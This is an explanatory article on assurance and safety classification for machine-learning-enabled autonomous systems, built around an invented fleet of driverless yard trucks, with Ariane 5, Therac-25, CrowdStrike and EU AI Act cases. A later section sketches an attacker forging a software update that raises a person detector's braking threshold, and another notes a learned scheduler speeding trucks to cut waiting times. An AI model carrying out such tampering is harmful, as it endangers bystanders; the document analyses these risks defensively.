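# Assurance for machine-learning-enabled autonomous systems: justified confidence, critical systems and safety-critical systems

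## What assurance and justified confidence mean for a system that decides by itself

In engineering, assurance means having good reasons to believe that a system will do what someone claims it will do. Regulators, buyers and insurers ask for such reasons before they depend on aircraft software, railway signals or medical devices. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a drone that inspects a pipeline, makes and carries out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. Many autonomous systems use machine learning (ML) for some of their decisions. An ML component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that people wrote. Autonomy and ML both make assurance harder to achieve. How strong the reasons must be depends on how serious a failure would be. Engineers call a system critical if its failure can cause serious loss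 of any kind, and safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or do comparable physical harm.

The standard definition of assurance is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". It comes from *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary volume of the 15026 series, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. This second edition replaced the 2019 edition in December 2025 and kept the definition unchanged. Justified confidence is belief in a claim, held no more strongly than the available evidence and reasoning support.

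### Twenty driverless trucks

An invented example makes each part of the definition easier to examine. A freight company has a fenced yard where 20 driverless trucks, with nobody in their cabs, move trailers between loading docks and parking bays. Each truck runs 5,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 100,000 hours. Loaders, mechanics and visiting drivers walk in the same yard and cross each truck's path ten times per hour of operation, or a million times a year across the fleet. Every truck has cameras and an ML person detector, which must find people in the camera images so that the truck can brake. A second ML component, the scheduler, assigns trailers to trucks.

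The company wants to tell the safety inspectorate that its trucks are safe, but that statement is too vague to assure. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that specifies a property, the limits within which the property must stay, how much uncertainty about those limits is tolerable, and how long and under what conditions the claim applies. The company could instead make a claim that an inspector can check and could find to be false: over the next twelve months, the trucks will strike people at less than a stated rate per hour of running, with a stated allowance for uncertainty about that rate, as long as they stay inside the yard fence, below 20 km/h, and out of fog and snow.

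The last part of the claim sets out the trucks' operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Evidence gathered for one ODD may be of little use in another. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops in the United States, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and that nobody can settle it once and for all. If the company opens a second yard on a public road, it has to re-examine every test it ran in the first.

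The evidence needed to justify confidence also depends on whose confidence is meant. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, writes from the research department of DNV, a company that sells assurance, and counts as a stakeholder anyone the system's behaviour affects, including bystanders who gain nothing from it. In the yard, the stakeholders include the company, the inspectorate, the insurer and a loader who never asked for driverless trucks. The same file will not satisfy them all. Haugen points out that people differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate before accepting a statement, and that their prior beliefs affect how they take new evidence. ISO/IEC/IEEE give the rule of thumb that the more someone depends on a system, the stronger the grounds they will demand, so the loader may ask for more than the finance department.

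The grounds consist of evidence (test results, inspections, simulations, audits) and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. Engineers often present both in a document called an assurance case. Haugen warns that "confidence" has two senses, and that assurance has to deal with both. One is a statistical measure of uncertainty, which needs robust data, and a new system with rare accidents provides very little. The other is a feeling, which grows when a story is coherent and easy to follow, whether or not it is true.

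In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue for a stricter style of assurance, in which the steps of reasoning are deductive even where this means collecting more evidence. They consider a justification finished when "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision" (quoted in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025). This test is demanding, but it allows doubts that would not change the decision. In practice, every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and Haugen observes that engineers often stop at compliance with an international standard, assuming that the standard records good industry practice. For AI there may be no settled practice to record, in which case compliance alone is a weak justification.

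### What other definitions change

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, replaces "justified confidence" with "sufficient confidence". It also specifies the claim, which ISO/IEC/IEEE leave open. The system, within its defined scope, must achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle. The yard company could satisfy the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition with a narrow claim about braking distance. Under the defence definition, its claim would also have to cover the trucks' usefulness, and every year until the company scraps them.

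The change from "justified" to "sufficient" matters because confidence can be justified but still too low to act on. Ten quiet days in the yard justify a little confidence in the trucks, but not nearly enough to send them out among people. Decision-makers who are easily satisfied may also find their confidence sufficient when the evidence doesn't justify it. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the claim and have accepted it. They prescribe no level of performance or risk, and they leave it to developers to set up the procedure for finding out whether stakeholders have reached that point. Anyone who has to approve the trucks therefore needs both terms, to judge whether the evidence supports their confidence and whether that confidence is high enough to act on.

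Topcu and colleagues go further from the standard and describe assured autonomy as "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society". On this wording, if the company fits better brakes, that counts as assurance because it mitigates a risk. On the ISO/IEC/IEEE wording, the new brakes make the claim more likely to be true but give nobody grounds to believe it until someone tests them. Haugen similarly holds that assurance is about knowledge, while risk management covers both knowledge and intervention. The broader wording suits a national research programme, but the narrower one is better for an assessor because it separates improving a truck from finding out how good it is.

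Some engineers use "assurance" for the confidence itself. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines it as justified confidence, or the provision of it, that a system has the dependability it needs. Taken literally, this definition means that a thorough file nobody has read provides no assurance yet, whereas under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition the grounds for confidence already exist.

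### Safety, reliability, trust and certification

Safety is a fact about the trucks, and assurance concerns what people have reason to believe about that fact. The trucks might be safe on their first morning, before anyone can know it. ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The risk comes from hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. One example is a truck rolling towards a person whom its detector has not registered. Harm follows only if the person stays in the way and nothing else stops the truck. ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing is broken, because a sensor has limits or the specification had a gap. Many failures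 of ML components are of this second kind.

Safety is also a property of the whole system. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, their report on an April 2024 seminar of researchers and industrial engineers, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues even call a "safety metric" for an ML component a contradiction. Suppose the person detector misses one crossing in 10,000, or 100 a year over a million crossings. Whether those misses injure anyone depends on the truck's speed, its brakes, any other sensors and whether the person jumps out of the way. The detector's miss rate is important, but a claim about injuries must also account for these other factors.

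A system is reliable if it performs as required over time, but this does not make it safe. A truck can run all year without a fault and still be dangerous because its detector cannot recognise a kneeling mechanic. An unreliable system can also be harmless, as with a truck that stalls twice a week but may never hurt anyone.

Trust differs from justified confidence. After six months without an accident, the loaders may come to trust the trucks and walk closer to them without having seen any test results. Haugen connects confidence with demonstrated capability, and trust with the intentions of a responsible agent, who earns it over time. On that view, the loaders' trust is something the company can earn but its trucks cannot, since trucks can only merit confidence.

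Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets set requirements. It can add to assurance, and *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an assurance activity alongside compliance with standards and testing. But a certificate covers only those requirements. The inspectorate would learn nothing about the person detector from a certificate for the trucks' brakes and steering.

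### Two ways to fail

Haugen uses the term "assurance risk" for the danger of making a wrong decision because of weak knowledge. The decision-maker might accept a false claim or reject a true one.

Unfounded confidence often leads people to accept a false claim. The yard company runs a two-week demonstration in June, in dry weather, with all its staff in orange vests. No truck touches anyone, and the managers approve the fleet. They sincerely believe the trucks are safe, but the demonstration gives them no evidence of how the trucks would behave around a visiting driver in a dark coat on a December evening. Kapusta and colleagues describe a less obvious way for unfounded confidence to arise. A security team tests a robot for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, but nobody checks whether a doctored image could make the ML component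 steer the robot into danger. The robot passes both reviews, and people assume the reviewers examined more than they did. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues report on agreed that ignorance can produce unjustified confidence, since people who do not know what might go wrong will not notice which tests are missing.

Now suppose the trucks would perform as claimed, but the manufacturer kept no record of the training data and ran no tests that an outsider could repeat. An inspector who rejects them has made the right decision on the available evidence, but a sound system goes unused. The consequences that Topcu and colleagues list are longer and costlier development, insurance that nobody can get or afford, and the loss of the technology's benefits when people need them. The delay also contributes to injuries if the human-driven trucks in the yard hurt people in the meantime.

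A stricter threshold accepts fewer bad systems but rejects more good ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is a reason to start collecting it while the trucks are still being designed.

### Autonomy by degrees, and the missing driver

Autonomy is a system's capacity to achieve goals independently of external control, and it comes in degrees. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. At the top level, the system can operate without human supervision. At lower levels, a computer may suggest an action and wait for approval, or give a person a short time to veto it. One machine can operate at several levels at once. The yard's scheduler could propose a plan each morning for a dispatcher to approve. The person detector cannot wait for approval, because a truck at 20 km/h covers more than five metres a second and nobody could approve each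 use of the brakes in time.

Conventional assurance relies on the human more than it may appear to. When engineers grade a hazard under ISO 26262, they consider, among other things, controllability, which is roughly whether the driver could still avert the harm. Koopman and Widen note that this is hard to apply to a vehicle with no driver. They name four jobs that engineers have traditionally left to the driver: coping with surprises in an open world, keeping within the vehicle's operating limits, fitting in with other road users, and obeying legal and ethical constraints. In a driverless vehicle, all four pass to the machine or to whoever supports it remotely.

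Operating limits illustrate this. An aircraft manufacturer can restrict its safety claim to certain weather and rely on the pilot to avoid the rest. Similarly, a human truck driver slows down or parks if fog drifts into the yard. A driverless truck has to detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD), which is difficult in itself, and then stop somewhere that does not block an ambulance. Where it stops matters. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department reported interference from robotaxis, some of which had stopped as a precaution.

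Koopman and Widen's starkest example is a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It braked hard and stopped, but then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. A human driver would have had a chance to get out and look. Koopman and Widen grant that human drivers make all these kinds of mistake too, and a largely nominal supervisor is a poor safeguard. They also describe a driver-assistance system whose users were meant to stay attentive, but which was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. Little human supervision therefore does not always mean more accidents, but it removes the step "and if that fails, the driver will deal with it" from the argument for the trucks, and something else has to replace that step. When Abeywickrama and colleagues brought together six British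 regulatory and assurance bodies in 2024, the evidence the participants listed included proof that operators can intervene when needed.

### What a learned component lacks

Much of the evidence for an assurance argument comes from verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the real need. If the yard company specifies a detector that finds people who are standing or walking, a detector that does so every time passes verification. The specification still fails validation, because it leaves out people who are kneeling, such as a mechanic uncoupling a trailer.

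For conventional software, engineers break a written requirement into smaller ones and trace each to specific lines of code and tests. A reviewer can follow the chain in either direction. Reviewers also have a good idea of what to look for because, as Troubitsyna and colleagues explain, hardware obeys physical laws, software obeys logical ones, and engineers have built models of how each fails.

Engineers can specify that a system must recognise people, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a person, so the model has to learn them from training data. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what the engineer understands by the task and the features on which the model bases its output. Koopman and Widen give the example of a model that may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person because its training data included too few people in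 yellow clothing. A reviewer who checked the program line by line would find no faulty line. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists "specifiability" among the main challenges because training can also introduce behaviours that are not in the specification. Engineers then have to find these behaviours, judge their effect on safety, and accept or reject them.

Testing alone cannot replace the missing specification. Kapusta and colleagues note that small changes in the input to a modern ML model can produce chaotic changes in its output, so a pass on one image is limited evidence about a very similar one. Troubitsyna and colleagues see no reason for an ML component to overturn established system safety practice, since safety is a property of the whole system. They ask for more rigour in that practice and for new methods to connect requirements with data. However, because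 engineers still lack a theory of how learned models work that they could use to decide what to test and control, they conclude that such models belong for now only in functions whose failure people are willing to accept.

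## Deciding whether a system is critical or safety-critical

If learned models belong only in functions whose failure people are willing to accept, someone has to work out the possible consequences of each failure. Engineers begin by asking whether the system is critical. *Critical Systems Engineering*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides adapted from the software engineer Ian Sommerville, defines a system as critical if its failure could put lives at risk, harm its surroundings or threaten the survival of the organisation that runs it. A system can fail even while meeting its specification, as a truck would if it ran over a kneeling mechanic.

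### Four kinds of critical system

Engineers usually use the terms safety-critical, mission-critical, business-critical and security-critical. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, use all four for systems whose failure can cause significant financial harm, environmental damage, injury or death. A pacemaker is safety-critical because its failure can kill the patient. A space probe's navigation system is mission-critical because the probe returns no scientific data if it fails, though nobody gets hurt. A bank's accounting system is business-critical because the bank loses money and customers when it stops. A system that holds secrets or controls access to other systems is security-critical.

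One system can be several kinds of critical system. A leak of a hospital's patient records is a security failure. If the records are unavailable for a day, the hospital loses income, and if the system fails to show a patient's allergy, a doctor may prescribe a drug that kills the patient.

Every safety-critical system is critical, because death and injury are serious losses, but some critical systems, such as the bank's accounting system, are not safety-critical. According to IEEE's explanatory page *Safety Critical*, this difference determines which standards apply to a function.

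*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes how engineers who build fault-tolerant computers judge the seriousness of a failure. They call a failure benign if its cost is on the same scale as the benefit of normal operation, and catastrophic if its cost is incomparably greater. In the yard, sending one trailer to the wrong dock is benign because it costs about as much as a correct move earns. A week in which no trailer moves could be catastrophic because the company could lose its largest customer. This comparison works fairly well for money, but Rushby reports an objection to using it for safety, where engineers consider only how grave the consequences are. If a truck kills a loader, the yard's profits have no bearing on how serious that failure is.

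### Where engineers disagree about "safety-critical"

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill people, but whether damage to property also counts depends on the definition. If a driverless truck's steering fails and the truck hits an empty warehouse at night, the resulting fire might destroy the building without injuring anyone. The IEEE page's definition covers significant property damage and major environmental harm as well as death and serious injury, so the steering would still be safety-critical. Someone who reserves the term for harm to people would call the fire a business loss.

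Other definitions of "safety-critical" are wider still. *SWE-205*, NASA's guidance on identifying safety-critical software, extends the term to anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure. The abstract of Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) defines the term by loss of life, significant property damage and environmental damage, but the introduction gives a "customary meaning" that includes substantial economic loss.

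Knight prefers a broad category because some systems look harmless until someone traces the consequences of their failure. For example, a telephone system failure that cut off the 911 emergency number in the United States for a long time would certainly cause serious injury or death. Knight also includes software that engineers use to design other things. In May 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alerted reactor operators to two structural analysis programs with 150 reported errors between them. The Commission did not know how nuclear plants had used the programs in their safety analyses. Such software does not control a reactor, unlike the embedded controllers that Sommerville's textbook, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Safety-critical systems*, calls primary safety-critical software. The yard's equivalent is the simulator that the company uses to test its person detector. If a bug in the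 simulator makes every simulated person easy to see, the detector will pass tests that it should fail.

If the definition of "safety-critical" includes economic loss, the term means almost the same as "critical". The yard's scheduler would get the same label as its person detector, and engineers could no longer use the label to see where someone could get hurt. An assessor can still trace consequences a long way, as Knight does, without adopting the widest definition. Writing the kind of loss beside the label, for example "safety-critical: death or serious injury", lets readers with different definitions see what the assessor meant. For the trucks, the company counts death, serious injury, and severe damage to property or the environment. Legal tests, such as the one for a "safety component" in the EU AI Act, need separate treatment. Some severity scales also use "critical" for a grade of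 harm.

The term "safety-related" causes similar confusion. Some engineers call a function "safety-critical" if its failure can lead to harm on its own, and "safety-related" if its failure is dangerous only when something else also fails or a person makes a mistake. A truck's reversing alarm is safety-related in this sense, because a silent alarm hurts nobody as long as the person detector works. But IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses "safety-related" for both kinds of function.

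The narrower usage can also leave systems with too little scrutiny. Suppose the company adds a radar braking system as a backup to the camera-based detector. The failure of just one system would no longer lead to a collision, so an assessor could call both safety-related rather than safety-critical and relax the requirements on each. People in the yard would then depend on two systems that nobody had examined closely. NASA avoids this by treating software as safety-critical if it controls or mitigates a hazard, whether or not another protection exists.

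### A procedure for classifying functions

Assessors classify each function separately, and a system is safety-critical if any of its functions is. They start by listing everything the system does, including during start-up, maintenance and emergencies. The list should also include unneeded functions left over from an older product.

For each function, the assessor asks what happens if it gives a wrong response, gives a correct response outside the required time, or gives no response. Rushby describes these three types of failure, and the last two are easy to forget. He gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a program protects a nuclear reactor by checking a series of measurements and marking any that are out of range. Certain combinations of marks shut the reactor down. If the program starts with every measurement marked as normal and stalls halfway, the reactor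 may keep running when it should stop, which is a safety failure. A better program starts with every measurement marked as out of range and clears each one after checking it. If this version stalls, the reactor is safe but the operator loses electricity production, which is a business failure.

The assessor then traces how each failure could lead to harm, working forwards from a failure ("what if the camera freezes?") or backwards from a hazard ("what could make a truck drive towards a person?"). The hazard has to be something the system can influence. Rushby explains that in air traffic control, whether two aircraft collide depends partly on the pilots, so the control system's hazard is aircraft coming too close, for instance within two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Working backwards can find problems that testing misses. Rushby cites a two-day analysis of a spacecraft control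 program of more than 1,250 lines, which found a sequence of events that could have destroyed the spacecraft and that an independent test team had missed.

NASA's guidance turns this step into a checklist, based on NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022). Software is safety-critical if it does at least one of the following:

- causes or contributes to a hazard
- controls or mitigates a hazard
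- controls a safety-critical function
- limits the damage once a hazardous event has occurred
- detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action

An assessor who looked only for software that causes accidents would miss most of this list. For example, a fire-suppression program doesn't start fires, but people can be injured if it fails during one.

Next, the assessor lists anyone who could step in to prevent the harm. A person should count only if they would notice the problem, understand it, and have the time and means to act. A supervisor who watches 20 trucks on one screen probably fails at least two of these conditions when a loader steps out from behind a trailer.

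The assessor can classify the function only after that, and the class applies to its use in a particular setting. Rushby points out that examining software on its own may not show how it could contribute to an accident. The same person detector would be harmless in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

Finally, the assessor records the assumptions behind the classification. If one assumption is that nobody works in the yard at night, the company will know to reassess the system when it hires a night shift. Three well-known failures show what can happen when engineers skip parts of this work.

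### Ariane 5: a function that nobody needed

On 4 June 1996, the European Space Agency's (ESA's) first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). Nobody died, but the rocket was carrying four satellites for Cluster, a mission to study how the Sun and the Earth interact. ESA's *History of Cluster 1* (1999) describes the loss as ten years of work, and Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* puts the project's cost at $500 million.

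The fault was in software from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The software aligned the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. According to the official inquiry (copies at Clemson University and Bielefeld University), the alignment results had no use after lift-off. The function still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that did not apply to Ariane 5. Ariane 5 also built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so a value related to that velocity grew unexpectedly large. As BTW Media recounts, the software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer. The conversion failed because a signed 16-bit integer cannot exceed 32,767, and the unit shut down, as its specification required.

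The rocket carried a backup unit, but it was identical and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. Without valid guidance, the rocket's nozzles swung to their extreme positions and it turned sharply.

No other function used the alignment function's result after lift-off, so an assessor who considered only the effect of a wrong result would have found none. The disaster happened because the error response switched off a unit that the rocket could not fly without. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises running a software function in flight only if the rocket needs it, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

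Ariane 5 is a standard example of a mission-critical failure, yet Knight lists it among safety-critical ones. Although no one died, the rocket can still count as safety-critical because the classification depends on the harm a failure could cause, and a rocket that leaves its course could fall on people. It carries a self-destruct system for this reason, and that system is safety-critical on even the narrowest definition. ESA reported that the system worked correctly on the failed flight when the links between the boosters and the core stage broke.

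### Therac-25: the protection that engineers removed

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died of their injuries. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, while estimates for some of the overdoses exceed 15,000 rads.

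The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam, with a metal target between the beam and the patient. In some of the accidents, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. The fault depended on timing, so testers who typed slowly would not have triggered it.

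Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stopped the beam if the settings did not match. The Therac-20 contained a similar software fault, but its interlocks prevented overdoses. The manufacturer left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, so this kind of fault could kill patients. It did not consider programming errors in its safety analysis because it assumed that extensive testing had reduced them.

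The human operators offered little protection. The screen showed a message such as "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the machine stopped so often for minor faults that operators were used to pressing a key to continue. The trained person supervising each treatment had no way to know that an overdose had just occurred, and could repeat it with one keystroke.

### CrowdStrike: a business failure that reached hospitals

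On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon read a 21st input value when the program had supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so this error crashed the entire computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected machines needed repair by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

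For most customers this was a business failure. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and shops and banks could not serve people. But hospitals also postponed procedures, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble with their 911 lines.

Knight had warned about emergency lines 22 years earlier, and gave an example of the harm such failures can cause. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service replaced manual dispatch with a computer system across the whole city at once. As demand rose during the day, the system became almost unusable and ambulances arrived late. Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were injured as a result.

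Falcon's class depends on where it is used. On an advertising agency's laptops, it is business-critical and security-critical. In an emergency call centre that cannot work without its computers, it is also safety-critical, because its failure stops the dispatch of ambulances. A call centre that can switch to paper and radio within a minute can reasonably argue for a lower class, provided its staff have practised the switch. CrowdStrike could not assess this for every customer, so each customer had to work out how a failure could lead to harm in its own operations, including a failure of software bought for office security.

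### Classifying the yard trucks

The yard company lists the functions of its fleet and asks the same questions about each. Four of these functions show how the results can differ.

| Function | If it acts wrongly | If it acts late | If it does not act | Who could step in | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Truck takes a person for part of the background, or brakes for a shadow | Truck brakes too late | Truck drives on | Nobody in time | Safety-critical |
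| Scheduler, which assigns trailers to trucks | Trailer goes to the wrong dock | Trucks and drivers wait | Yard comes to a halt | Dispatcher | Business-critical |
| Reversing alarm | People learn to ignore it | Warning comes too late | No warning | The person at risk, if they look round | Safety-related, or safety-critical on NASA's criteria |
| Remote software update | Faulty or hostile software reaches the trucks | A known fault stays in service | A known fault stays in service | Engineer who approves the update | Security-critical and safety-critical |

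The person detector is safety-critical because there is little time to react. A truck moving at 20 km/h travels another 11 metres in two seconds, and no remote supervisor could reliably make up for a delay of that length.

The scheduler is harder to classify. Like the detector, it is an ML component, but that does not affect its class. A poor plan can leave trailers standing for hours and cost the company money. It cannot make a truck hit someone, because each truck sets its own speed and brakes for people regardless of its destination.

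This reasoning depends on assumptions that the company has to record. One is that no trailer carries dangerous goods, because the scheduler could start a fire by parking incompatible chemicals side by side. Another is about how often people cross the trucks' paths. If the scheduler sent most of the trucks past the canteen at lunchtime, people would cross more often and the detector would miss more of them. Someone who reads NASA's first criterion strictly might therefore say that the scheduler already contributes to a hazard. The company can answer this objection by fixing the permitted routes and checking the crossing rate, but the objection is correct if the company does neither.

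### When a change moves a function across the line

After a year, the company wants to clear its afternoon backlog. Until now, each truck has limited itself to 10 km/h beside the loading docks. The company removes this limit and lets the scheduler choose any speed below 20 km/h. Because its training rewards short waiting times, the scheduler soon sends trucks past the docks at 19 km/h.

Suppose a loader steps out five metres ahead of a truck. The detector and brakes need half a second to respond, and the loaded truck then slows by three metres per second every second. The stopping distance is

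distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second, the truck stops in about 2.7 metres. At 19 km/h, or 5.3 metres per second, it needs about 7.3 metres and is still moving at roughly 13 km/h when it reaches the loader, even though the detector has worked exactly as before.

The scheduler now influences whether a collision happens, so it contributes to a hazard and is safety-critical, even if nobody has rewritten its code. The engineers who approved the change may not have considered it a safety matter, because the trucks stay within their operational design domain (ODD), which allows any speed below 20 km/h. The company could keep the scheduler from being safety-critical by restoring a speed limit on board each truck and making sure the scheduler cannot override it. The limit would then be safety-critical, but it would be far easier to check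 than a learned scheduler.

Less visible changes can have the same effect. Under an older NASA test, sharing a processor with safety-critical software is a warning sign. If the company moved the scheduler onto the trucks' computers to save money, a heavy planning task could take processing time from the person detector and delay its response.

For these reasons, NASA allows for reassessment as software develops or changes. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) likewise stresses that when a system's operating context changes, someone has to assure its safety again. In the yard, the recorded assumptions make reassessment manageable. For example, an engineer can check a proposed change against the assumption "The scheduler does not control speed" in a few minutes.

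### How an attack turns a security failure into a safety failure

The truck failures discussed so far were unintentional, but an attacker might want the trucks to fail. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), argues that engineers need to distinguish safety from security, which is difficult in Chinese because *anquan* means both. Zhao borrows Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, while security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao grants that this is not a complete definition, but it shows how the two are connected, since an attacker can damage a system in a way that makes it damage something else.

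In one of Zhao's examples, an attacker gets past the check on a vehicle's remote software updates and installs an update that changes a threshold in its perception system. Suppose this happened to the yard's trucks. Their person detector gives each shape in the camera image a score between 0 and 1, and the truck brakes for anything above 0.5. The attacker raises the threshold to 0.95. The learned model is unchanged, and the trucks still stop for a person standing upright in good light, but they no longer stop for a kneeling mechanic who scores 0.8. If the detector's miss rate rises from one crossing in 10,000 to one in 100, the fleet goes from 100 misses a year to 10,000.

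The company's test results are no evidence of safety after a hostile update, because the trucks no longer run the software that was tested. Calculations based on random faults don't help either. Two independent cameras seldom break in the same minute, but one hostile update can reach all 20 trucks at once, and the attacker can time it for the busiest shift. A safety argument that relies on one truck or sensor making up for another has to account for such an attack.

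Safety measures can also weaken security. Zhao notes that engineers often add remote diagnostic connections, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels to make a system safer, but all of these give attackers a way in. If the company installs a remote emergency stop, someone who steals access to it could halt every truck, perhaps leaving one blocking the fire lane.

Knight and Zhao draw different conclusions from such links. Knight would count many systems that only carry information as safety-critical, because attacks on them can have such severe consequences. Zhao holds that a security problem can defeat a safety argument without itself being a safety problem. Reviewers who don't distinguish security problems from safety problems may ask whether the company has listed every hazard but never ask who could forge an update. Knight's approach is useful for deciding how much a system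 matters, and Zhao's for deciding what evidence to request. For the yard's update system, the company needs a hazard analysis of what a bad update could make a truck do, and a threat analysis of who could send one and what would stop them.

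## How EU law decides what counts as a safety component

The yard company's classes have no legal force. If its trucks run in the European Union, the company and the trucks' manufacturer must also find out whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies any of the fleet's software as a "high-risk" AI system. The Act permits high-risk systems, but their providers, roughly the companies that put them on the market, must meet requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight and other matters. Whether software inside a machine is high-risk usually depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of that term in July 2026.

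### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, Article 6(1), covers products and their safety components. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. In short, a provider has to answer four questions:

1. Is it an AI system? It must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.
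2. Does one of the product laws listed in Annex I cover it, or cover the product it belongs to? The list includes laws on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft.
3. Is it a product in its own right, or a safety component of one?
4. Does the product law require a third party to assess the product before sale?

The system is high-risk if all four answers are yes. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. On the European Commission's reading, a product with this option still counts as needing third-party assessment under the fourth question, so the manufacturer can't use the option to avoid the high-risk class. In the July regulation, the EU confirmed that manufacturers keep the option when a product contains high-risk AI, as long as the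 standards they follow also cover the AI requirements. An assessment that the law requires only because of, say, radio interference does not count for the fourth question.

The second route, Article 6(2), makes a system high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, regardless of product laws. These uses range from biometrics to the administration of justice, and one entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure.

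The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting a final version. In September 2026 the Commission still described the guidelines as a draft on its *Critical Infrastructure* help page.

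### Purpose or consequence

The original Article 3(14) defined a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The European Commission describes the first test as based on intent and the second as based on consequences. A vision system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area passes the first test because its provider intends it to prevent injury. A system that times the closing of lift doors may be intended only to make the lift efficient, but it passes the second test because a malfunction could injure someone.

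The European Union kept both tests in July and added an explanation of the first. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety of persons or property". A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes systems used "solely" for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. A new paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The lift-door system is therefore still a safety component, even if the manufacturer sells it only as a way to shorten waiting times.

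The change is smaller than it may seem, because the Commission's draft already explained "safety function" in almost the same words. But the definition mentions property and paragraph 1b does not, which leaves some cases unclear. Suppose the yard's trucks are electric, and a learned program that schedules charging to cut the electricity bill overheats a battery and burns down a locked, empty warehouse. The program fits the definition because it endangers property. Paragraph 1a might still exclude it as pure optimisation, and paragraph 1b would not clearly include it again. A court could read "health and safety" as shorthand for the definition's longer phrase, or decide that a program able to start fires is not confined to non-safety matters. Until a court rules, a cautious provider would treat the program as a safety component.

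### Safety components in critical infrastructure

Annex III of the Act covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, these components are included because their failure may endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

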